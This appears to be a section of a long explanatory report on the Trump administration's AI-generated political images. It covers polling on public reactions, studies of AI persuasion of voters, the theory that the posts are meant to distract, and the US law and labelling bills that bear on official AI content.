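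The pollsters did not ask where people had seen the videos, and many Democrats may have come across them in news reports. Still, the pattern fits the view of Alex Mahadevan of MediaWise, who told DW that the White House posts AI images for shock and engagement, and that "unfortunately, if you look at the engagement, it works really well".

### What people think of the posts

YouGov then showed everyone in the poll the three videos and asked whether they approved of Trump posting each one.

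| Video | Everyone: approve / disapprove | Democrats: disapprove | Independents: disapprove | Republicans: approve / disapprove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "King Trump" jet | 19% / 70% | 96% | 72% | 42% / 43% |
| Obama's arrest | 21% / 69% | 95% | 73% | 48% / 38% |
| "Trump Gaza" | 20% / 66% | 93% | 71% | 45% / 35% |

Republicans were split on all three videos, and none had majority approval among them. They most often described the jet video as "funny" (43%). Of all respondents, 21% found it funny and 60% called it unpresidential.

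YouGov chose three of the most provocative videos, so the results may not apply to milder posts, such as a picture of Trump as a Jedi. Some of the disapproval was also unrelated to Trump, because 62% of Americans disapproved of AI-made online videos in general. YouGov's *Do you approve or disapprove of the AI‑generated images and videos* (2025) asked 5,724 adults a broader question on 21 October, about the AI images and videos "posted by Donald Trump on social media". The most common answer, at 45%, was probably strong disapproval. After watching the jet video, 61% strongly disapproved of it.

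The videos were also less popular than the president. A week later, 41% of adults approved of the way Trump was doing his job, according to ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026). That is about twice the share who approved of any of the three videos.

The picture of Trump as a Jesus-like figure did even worse. On 17–20 April 2026, The Economist/YouGov (2026) showed 1,707 adult citizens an image from Truth Social, evidently this one, and asked, "What is your reaction to seeing this image?" 11% liked it, 23% disliked it but thought it unimportant, 48% hated it and 18% gave some other answer. The question offered two negative answers and one positive one, which may have raised the negative total.

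Other pollsters found much the same, though. In Angus Reid Institute's *Roiling the religious right*, 68% of Americans said the picture went too far. Only half of Trump's MAGA supporters thought he meant it as a joke, which weakens the defence that viewers can see the humour. The ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,560 adults on 24–28 April found that 87% reacted negatively, including 79% of Republicans and 80% of Trump voters, according to Axios' *Poll* (2026).

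Yet most white evangelical Protestants disliked the picture but still approved of Trump. About nine in ten had a negative view of it and about seven in ten approved of his overall performance, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so at least six in ten must have held both views. His approval in that group had dropped by ten points, but the picture may not be the only cause, because religious leaders had also criticized the war with Iran and the immigration crackdown.

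This is a reason to be careful with polls in which people predict their own behaviour. In Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), a June poll of 1,000 people, the most common answer was that the respondent would penalise a candidate for using AI, but many who said so might forgive a candidate they already liked.

### Votes

Chopra's AFP report mentioned Trump's images alongside a study in *Nature* in which talking to an AI chatbot changed voters' preferences. The study is good evidence about chatbots, but it did not test images.

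According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), David Rand and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans about two months before the 2024 election and asked how likely they were to vote for Trump or Kamala Harris. Each person then had a text conversation with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to argue for one of the two candidates. The researchers instructed the chatbot to be polite, use facts and respond to the person's own views. After the conversation, they measured the participants' preferences again.

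In *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, Waldron (2026) reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward Trump. The points measure preference, not the percentage of people who switched sides. Rand told Scientific American that the American effect was not huge. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

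Trump's pictures lack most of what made the chatbots persuasive. The chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts, and discussing policy worked better than discussing personality. A picture of Trump in golden armour contains no facts, is all about personality, and can't answer a doubtful voter's objections. But Rand pointed out that a chatbot persuades only people who choose to talk to it, whereas a picture can reach people who are scrolling past.

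*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) includes an experiment with material slightly closer to Trump's videos. Its 5,267 participants either chatted with an AI about immigration, transgender rights or the minimum wage, watched a 30-to-60-second campaign advertisement, or did neither. The advertisement was as persuasive as the chatbot. So a short political video can change opinions, but these were ordinary advertisements arguing for a policy, not AI-generated fantasies.

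Research on AI political images mostly tracks how they spread. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025), for example, sorts them by purpose, from defamation to harmless art, but does not measure their effect on voters. The experiment with homemade deepfakes of invented scandals came closer to doing so, but its videos each made a specific accusation. None of these experiments tested whether flattering or mocking AI pictures from a president win votes.

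### Approval ratings and the midterms

Trump's approval fell while he was posting the images. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos series, it dropped from 45% in February 2025 to 37% in April 2026. AP-NORC (2026), a survey of 1,165 adults on 23–27 July, found it at 33%. In November 2026, YouGov reported that his net approval (approval minus disapproval) had reached a new low. Reuters described that month's midterm elections as a Democratic victory.

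In *Trump posts AI superhero memes as low approval on the economy*, Boak (2026) wrote for the Associated Press that the memes had not raised Trump's wider approval. His approval did not rise, but it might have been even lower without the memes, or higher. The United States was at war with Iran, and petrol cost $4.15 a gallon in September 2026, up nearly 30% in a year. In April, only 23% of adults approved of Trump's handling of the cost of living. These problems could easily have hidden any effect the memes had on his approval.

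The timing of changes in approval doesn't show whether the posts win support either. Approval rose from 39% in April 2025 to 43% that September, as the AI posts became more frequent, and then fell again. Part of the rise may also be due to a difference in the polls, since the April poll offered a "no opinion" answer and the September poll did not.

Many strategists would say the posts were never meant to persuade new voters. Kevin Madden, a Republican strategist, told Boak that the posts can energise Trump's base but the voters who decide the midterms "are not going to be won over with memes". If he is right, the benefit should appear as enthusiasm among supporters.

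Polls show little sign that the posts have won Trump support. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos series, the share of adults who strongly approve of him fell from 27% in February 2025 to 17% in April 2026. YouGov's *New polls on gerrymandering, political parties, and Trump's weakening support* reports a drop in strong approval from 34% at the start of the term to 18%. Pew Research Center (2026) found that overall approval among Republicans and people who lean Republican slipped from 73% in January 2026 to 68% in April. The posts may still have slowed the decline.

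The November 2026 midterms could not settle whether Trump's AI posts resonated with voters. The president's party usually loses ground in midterms, and Democrats already led by 49% to 44% among registered voters in April, before the surge of AI posts in May. To link the result to the images, a researcher would have to compare turnout or votes among similar people who had and had not seen them. Walter Scheirer of Notre Dame, however, told AFP in June that November would determine whether Trump's "AI fantasies" resonated with voters, Malay Mail reported.

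### Whether the posts are meant to distract

Nora Benavidez of Free Press told AFP that the images are "yet another strategic distraction". She argued that people debating whether Trump looks like Christ have less energy to challenge a war or rising prices. In the same report, Todd Belt of George Washington University gave a different explanation, which does not depend on anyone timing a post to bury a story. He said Trump was "flooding the information environment" with images that make him look powerful because he had failed to solve his problems.

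The idea that Trump's posts divert attention has some support from his first term. *Using the president's tweets to understand political diversion* (Lewandowsky, Jetter and Ecker, 2020) compared how often he tweeted the words "China", "jobs" and "immigration" with two years of New York Times and ABC evening news coverage of Robert Mueller's investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election.

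On days with more coverage of the investigation, Trump used those words more. Every two extra mentions were followed by nearly one fewer mention of Russia or Mueller in the next day's New York Times. The researchers found no such pattern for harmless subjects such as Brexit, skiing and gardening. The evidence that Trump changed the subject was stronger than the evidence that newspapers followed him. The researchers could not tell whether he did it deliberately.

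In *Distracting from the Epstein files?*, Peterson (2025) ran a similar test on Truth Social. Peterson compared "strategic diversion", in which a scandal changes what a leader posts, with an "always-on circus", in which the leader is always provocative. Peterson used software to convert the text of each post into numbers that represent its meaning, then measured how much each day's posts differed from the previous week's. The analysis covered 256 days between October 2024 and October 2025 and allowed for the month, the day of the week and recent posting patterns.

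When Fox News mentioned Jeffrey Epstein more often, Trump's posts became more unusual. A rise of one standard deviation in mentions was associated with a total rise of 0.28 standard deviations in unusualness over that day and the next three, with an uncertainty range of about 0.13 to 0.44. Future coverage did not predict the change, which makes it less likely that the posts caused the coverage. Peterson found no clear link with coverage on CNN or MSNBC.

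This is evidence against the view that the posts are purely a diversion, but it has little bearing on AI imagery. Peterson's method analyzes words, so it can measure almost nothing in a video posted without a caption, like "Trump Gaza". It also can't distinguish a change of subject from a change of tone. The AI video of Obama being arrested fits the diversion theory well, since Trump was under pressure over the Epstein files, but it also followed up his intelligence director's accusation against Obama.

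Many other AI posts drew attention to the news they were supposedly meant to hide. The sombrero videos were about the shutdown, and the jet video was a response to the protests, posted on the day they took place. On the evening of 9 May 2026, during an unpopular war with Iran, Trump posted pictures of burning warships and of Iran's navy at the bottom of the sea. NPR found that Iran was the second most common subject of all his posts in the first four months of 2026, appearing in 247 of them. If he had been trying to distract people from the war, he would probably have mentioned it less.

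A court challenge can't have started Trump's posts about the Lincoln Memorial Reflecting Pool, because he posted a picture of a bright blue pool on 9 May, before the case was filed. On 11 May, a conservation group asked a judge to stop the administration painting the pool blue, according to The Washington Times (2026). The next day, Trump posted an AI picture of Obama, Joe Biden and Nancy Pelosi wading in it, under the words "Dumacrats Love Sewage". His pictures of a chained alien followed his own administration's release of files on UFOs, according to The Standard's *Trump posts AI generated images of himself with chained alien*. They look more like publicity for the files than a distraction, although the release itself could have been a distraction.

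The bursts of 2026 also seem to cluster on weekends. Of six that journalists described between May and September, five fell on weekends, including Labor Day weekend. The timing could reflect habit or Natalie Harp's batches of approved drafts. The first two pictures on 9 May appeared nine seconds apart, which is consistent with batches. The war and high prices also lasted for months, so almost any burst would have coincided with bad news.

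Some of Trump's posts are hard to explain as part of any plan. On 1 March, the day after American forces bombed Iran, he posted 30 times. One post was a September 2024 article about Lady Gaga's father endorsing him. One night in February, he posted a video of a corgi reacting to a can of whipped cream.

A researcher could test whether the AI images are a planned distraction from bad news or just a habit by first listing the days with damaging news without looking at Trump's feed. The researcher could then count the AI images that followed and compare them with the same weekdays in quieter weeks. The counts would be about the same if posting were a habit, but a planned distraction would mean more images after bad news, especially news the White House did not expect, and the extra images would avoid the damaging subject. Internal messages would be better evidence. ICE's messages recorded White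 House demands for arrest footage, but no similar request for AI pictures to distract from a story has become public.

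## What law and government rules allow

Nekima Levy Armstrong's lawyer has cited the White House's altered photograph in her criminal case, but she would have great difficulty suing anyone over it because federal officials have immunities that private publishers lack. The main federal rule on government messages limits what agencies may spend money on and does not require pictures to be accurate.

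### The government's own speech

The First Amendment stops the government from restricting what private people say, but does not require it to be neutral when it speaks for itself. In *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), a religious group asked a Utah city to install the group's monument in a public park that already displayed the Ten Commandments. The Supreme Court let the city refuse, because permanent monuments in a public park are the city's own speech. By the same reasoning, the White House can post an image of Trump as Superman without giving his opponents equal space.

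Officials have less freedom when they use their power against other speakers. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a New York regulator was free to criticise the NRA harshly but could not pressure insurers into dropping it.

A judge made a similar distinction after the Education Department changed its employees' automatic email replies to include a sentence blaming Democratic senators for the 2025 shutdown. He wrote that political officials were "free to blame whomever they wish" but could not make civil servants their "unwilling spokespeople", The Blaze reported. The employees won because the department had presented its message as their own. Trump's fake Chuck Schumer voice also attributed words to someone who had not chosen them, but nobody forced Schumer himself to speak.

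Officials who call the posts satire are using a defence that courts developed for private critics. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the magazine had run a parody advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. The Supreme Court threw out the damages he had won for emotional distress. It held that a public figure seeking such damages must show that the publication contained a false statement of fact, and that the publisher knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

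That ruling would help the supporter who made the "King Trump" jet video, and might help Trump when he speaks as a private citizen. But courts have generally not treated the government as having free-speech rights of its own, so Congress would face far less constitutional difficulty in ordering an agency to label its AI pictures, or to stop posting them, than in giving a cartoonist the same order.

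### What a lawsuit would face

A libel claim needs a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. Most of the AI posts would not support a claim, because no reasonable viewer would take images such as a jet dropping sewage as fact. Viewers could believe the false photograph of Levy Armstrong crying, but crying is not disgraceful, so her lawyers would have to argue that the tears made her look weak or guilty. Many states also allow a claim for portraying someone in a "false light", which need not harm their reputation, but the Supreme Court of Minnesota, where she lives, declined to recognise that claim in 1998.

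She would then need a defendant she could sue for damages. In *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982), the Supreme Court gave presidents absolute immunity from damages for acts within the "outer perimeter" of their official duties. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), a criminal case, the Court added that most of a president's public communications probably fall within that perimeter, though a president may sometimes speak as a candidate or party leader. Campaigning is not an official act, so the claim that Trump's posts are ordinary campaigning would help someone suing him.

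Presidential immunity has not always protected Trump. In January 2024 a jury ordered him to pay the writer E. Jean Carroll $83.3 million for statements he made about her as president in 2019. But that case does not reliably show how a future one would end, because an appeals court had already ruled that he raised immunity too late.

Suing a White House employee is even harder. Under the Westfall Act of 1988, the attorney general can certify that an employee was acting within the scope of the job. The United States then replaces the employee as defendant, and the Federal Tort Claims Act governs the case. That act lets people sue the government for many kinds of wrong, but it excludes claims arising from libel, slander, misrepresentation and deceit, so courts dismiss those claims. In *United States v. Smith* (1991), the Supreme Court confirmed that employees keep this protection even when it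 leaves the person suing with no remedy.

A plaintiff can dispute the certification, but courts interpret the scope of a public job broadly. Students from Covington Catholic High School in Kentucky sued Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Deb Haaland over tweets about the students' 2019 encounter with a Native American activist. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit in 2020 because commenting on public events was part of the lawmakers' jobs. A communications aide who posts pictures for the White House has an even stronger claim to be acting within the scope of the job.

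The Constitution also provides little protection to people whose reputations the government damages. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police in Louisville, Kentucky, had sent about 800 merchants a flyer of "active shoplifters" that included the name and photograph of Edward Davis. He had been arrested for shoplifting but never convicted, and the charge was soon dismissed. The Supreme Court held that damage to reputation alone does not deprive a person of the "liberty" or "property" that the Constitution protects. To have a constitutional claim, Davis would have had to lose something more because of the flyer, such as a job or a legal right.

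Levy Armstrong did lose some of her liberty, but the loss came from the arrest and the charges, not the picture. She also would not be able to use the statute Davis sued under, which covers state and local officials. Congress has passed no equivalent for federal officials, and in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court made clear that it will almost never allow new kinds of damages claims against them without one.

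A musician may have a better case than a person whose face the government has altered. Congress lets copyright owners seek compensation from the United States in the Court of Federal Claims, so someone like Kenny Loggins can sue there when a government account uses a song without permission.

### The ban on spending for propaganda

Every year since 1951, Congress has barred agencies from spending appropriated money on "publicity or propaganda" that it has not authorised. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, has sorted violations into covert, self-aggrandising and purely partisan material.

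The best-known decision on covert material is GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* (2004). The health department had hired a public relations firm, Ketchum, to publicise a new law on prescription drug benefits. A subcontractor produced video packages for television stations, each with loose clips, fact cards and a finished news report. The English reports ended, "In Washington, I'm Karen Ryan reporting." The department had paid for Ryan's work, and she was not covering the law as a journalist. Forty stations aired at least some of the material in three weeks, and one in Baton Rouge ran a whole report with the suggested anchor introduction.

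The department argued that the stations knew where the packages came from because it had labelled them. GAO judged each part by its audience. It found the clips and cards lawful because they were for journalists, who knew the source, but ruled that the finished reports were covert propaganda because they were for viewers, who did not. Since the department had no money it could lawfully spend on it, it had also broken the Antideficiency Act, which forbids agencies to spend money Congress has not given them.

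In *Prepackaged News Stories* (2005), GAO told every agency that such stories, even accurate ones, were legal only if viewers could clearly see that the government had helped to make them. The Justice Department disagreed within a month. Its Office of Legal Counsel told agencies in *Whether Appropriations May Be Used for Informational Video News Releases* that the ban covers hidden advocacy but not purely informational material whose source is hidden. It also said that GAO, as part of the legislative branch, could not bind them.

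The disagreement about information hardly matters for AI posts, since nearly all of them are advocacy. The bigger problem is that "covert" refers to who made a message, not to whether someone has altered it. The White House posted the picture of Levy Armstrong under its own name, so GAO's reasoning about Karen Ryan does not apply. An agency would come closer to a violation if it secretly gave an AI video to a friendly influencer to publish. In 2015, GAO found that the Environmental Protection Agency had committed a violation of that kind by getting supporters to post a message without revealing that the agency had written it. Trump's feed mostly does the reverse, posting videos that his supporters made.

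The other two categories fit better. The definitions below come from GAO decisions quoted in Protect Democracy's *There Are No Federal Funds for Propaganda* (2026), an explainer from a group that campaigns against authoritarianism.

| Kind of material | GAO's definition | Closest AI post | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | Conceals the agency's role | None known | The account names the government |
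| Self-aggrandising | "Designed to glorify an agency or official" | Trump as Superman | It publicises the president's work |
| Purely partisan | No link to official duties, or meant to help a party | Jeffries and Schumer at the border wall | It concerns immigration policy |

Some posts, such as a picture of Trump as Superman, are hard to defend as official business. But GAO weighs the ban against an agency's need to tell the public about its work, so most cases are open to argument.

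The small cost of an AI picture is not a defence. Protect Democracy notes that GAO has recognised no minimum amount when applying similar restrictions, and has counted even a social media "like". On that view, the working time a federal employee spends uploading a picture to the president's account could be enough for a violation. Officials who knowingly overspend risk a fine of up to $5,000 and up to two years in prison, but only if the Justice Department prosecutes them.

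### Complaints in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent complaints concern shutdown messages, not AI. In November 2025 a group of senators asked GAO to investigate the messages as propaganda, according to the Office of Sen. Warren (2025). By March 2026 GAO was conducting a legal review of a partisan video from Kristi Noem's department. Three House Democrats, Thompson, Thanedar and McIver (2026), asked GAO to include in that review an airport video that blamed long queues on a "Democrat shutdown".

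The complaint closest to AI imagery came from the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW). CREW (2025) asked congressional leaders to investigate, among other things, "mysafespace", a White House parody of a social network with altered photographs of Democratic leaders and invented messages. CREW objected to using public money for partisan purposes, so its complaint would have been much the same if the photographs had been genuine.

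The Hatch Act, which restricts political activity by federal employees, has not stopped the messages either. It exempts the president and vice president. In September 2026, the office that enforces it declined to discipline agencies for partisan shutdown messages, though it warned against "derogatory" ones, according to *Watchdog won’t discipline agencies over partisan shutdown posts* (Newhouse, 2026).

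A much more expensive campaign did end up in court. Three television advertisements promoting Trump began running in September 2026 under a $20 million contract paid for by the Department of Homeland Security. One closely resembled a video from his 2024 campaign. Republican senators also objected, and the majority leader, John Thune, said taxpayers should not be paying. The White House called the advertisements public service announcements and compared them to the Biden administration's advertisements about COVID-19 vaccines. Miller (2026), in *DHS spends $20M in taxpayer funds on ad campaign promoting Trump administration*, reports that experts rejected the comparison because the new advertisements did not help anyone use a government programme. However, one of them carried the words "Paid for by the U.S. Government", which makes it hard to call covert.

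On 12 October a federal judge ordered the administration to cancel any further airings of its taxpayer-funded ads, when the campaign had only hours left to run (Klein and Stelter, 2026, *Judge orders Trump to halt taxpayer-funded ads with hours left*). The campaign had therefore reached most of its audience before the order, even though it had a contract and a broadcast schedule that a judge could interrupt. An AI-generated picture usually spreads even sooner, before anyone can file a complaint.

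### Labelling rules for agencies

President Biden's executive order 14110, issued in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to study ways of marking AI-made content and tracing its origin. The White House budget office was then to issue guidance to agencies on labelling and authenticating the digital content they publish, with the stated aim of strengthening public confidence in official material. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, before the budget office had issued that guidance.

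The revocation therefore did not remove any rule in effect that the posts would have broken. Even a finished rule would have been weak, because it would have covered agencies but not Trump's own account, and a president can change such guidance at will.

The budget office's current memorandum, M-25-21 (April 2025), requires each agency to write a policy on acceptable uses of generative AI, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). Its strictest safeguards apply to "high-impact" uses, not publicity, and it doesn't generally require agencies to label the pictures they publish. Homeland Security could still adopt a labelling rule for its own video generators.

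### Deepfake laws

The main federal deepfake law is the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. None of the administration's known posts contains such an image.

More than half of the states have laws on deepfakes in elections. These laws typically cover realistic fakes of candidates in the weeks or months before a vote, and many allow fakes that carry a disclosure. Minnesota's law, passed in 2023, requires intent to hurt a candidate or influence an election. Levy Armstrong was not a candidate, and Schumer, whose term runs until January 2029, was not on any ballot when Trump posted the fake of his voice.

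Broader laws raise First Amendment problems. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California ban on deceptive election deepfakes, in a case brought by a man who had parodied Kamala Harris using a cloned voice. A state would also have difficulty punishing a White House aide, because federal officials are largely immune from state prosecution for carrying out their duties.

### What X and Truth Social require

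In 2025, X's rules prohibited synthetic or manipulated media that could deceive people and lead to harm. The company could label or remove such posts but generally allowed memes and satire that did not cause serious confusion about whether they were real. The Levy Armstrong photograph plainly could deceive people, but X would have had to decide whether it could also cause serious harm. No law required the company to act if it did.

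Under the terms of service Truth Social published around its launch in 2022, users promised that their posts were not false or misleading. Read literally, that promise would have covered the medbed report, but Trump's media company would have to enforce it against Trump, the user most important to its business.

### A bill to label official AI content

On 10 December 2025, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and Pete Sessions, a Texas Republican, introduced the *Responsible and Ethical AI Labeling Act*, or REAL Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The bill would bar the president, the vice president and every agency employee from publishing content made or manipulated with generative AI unless it carried a prominent disclaimer in plain language. The disclaimer would have to state that AI was involved, explain briefly how the content was made or changed, and describe the technology.

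The bill exempts classified material, minor adjustments such as cropping, and AI-drafted text that staff have reviewed. It also exempts posts on personal accounts, but only if they are unrelated to the official's duties. Its coverage is therefore broader than the "official government channels" described in the Office of Rep. Foster's *Foster, Sessions Introduce Bipartisan Bill Requiring Government Agencies to Label Content* (2025). "Trump Gaza" promoted a foreign policy, so it would have needed a disclaimer even on Truth Social. It is arguable whether the football video with Cristiano Ronaldo would have needed one.

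The case for the bill is strongest for realistic pictures of the government's own work. The public often can't see an arrest for itself, and a disclaimer would tell people that a picture had been altered without their having to find the original. The bill also leaves officials free to post whatever they like. FedScoop reported that its sponsors want trust and transparency, not limits on the use of AI. The bill also avoids the trouble California had, because it regulates the government instead of private satirists. A broader bill, the AI Labeling Act, would require labels on AI-made content more generally, according to *Bill would require clear labels on AI-made content*, from the Office of Sen. Curtis. Private speakers could more easily challenge that bill.

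The bill has no exemption for satire. Critics could fairly call it absurd to require three separate explanations on a cartoon of alligators in ICE caps, since nobody needs the warning. But the administration would have a weak case against a short label. If viewers already know that a post is AI-made, as Vance argued about the sombreros, they would learn nothing new from two words in the corner. Congress could reasonably require a short label on cartoons and keep the full explanation for pictures that look real.

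Another objection is that the duty could delay urgent messages in an emergency, a concern raised by Congress.wiki, a site that summarises legislation. Delay matters more for an AI-translated flood warning than for a meme, and the budget office could deal with it by approving standard wording in advance.

The bill also applies only if AI was used. If the editor of the Levy Armstrong photograph used ordinary software, the bill would not have required the White House to add a disclaimer to the false picture. Requiring disclosure of any edit that changes the meaning of a real photograph would close that gap.

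Enforcement is the bill's weakest part. A president who broke the rule would have to retract the post, explain the violation and send a corrected version to the same audience. Agencies could discipline their staff, but nobody can discipline the president that way, and the bill sets no fines and gives the person depicted no right to sue. If an official kept breaking the rule, the head of GAO could order corrective steps. The executive branch would probably resist, citing *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot give executive power to the head of GAO, whom Congress can remove. The Justice Department used the same decision against GAO in 2005. The timetable also needs fixing, because the duty would begin 90 days after the bill became law, while the budget office would have 180 days to write the detailed rules.

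The House sent the bill to its Oversight Committee on the day Foster and Sessions introduced it, and Congress.wiki listed no further progress as of May 2026. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
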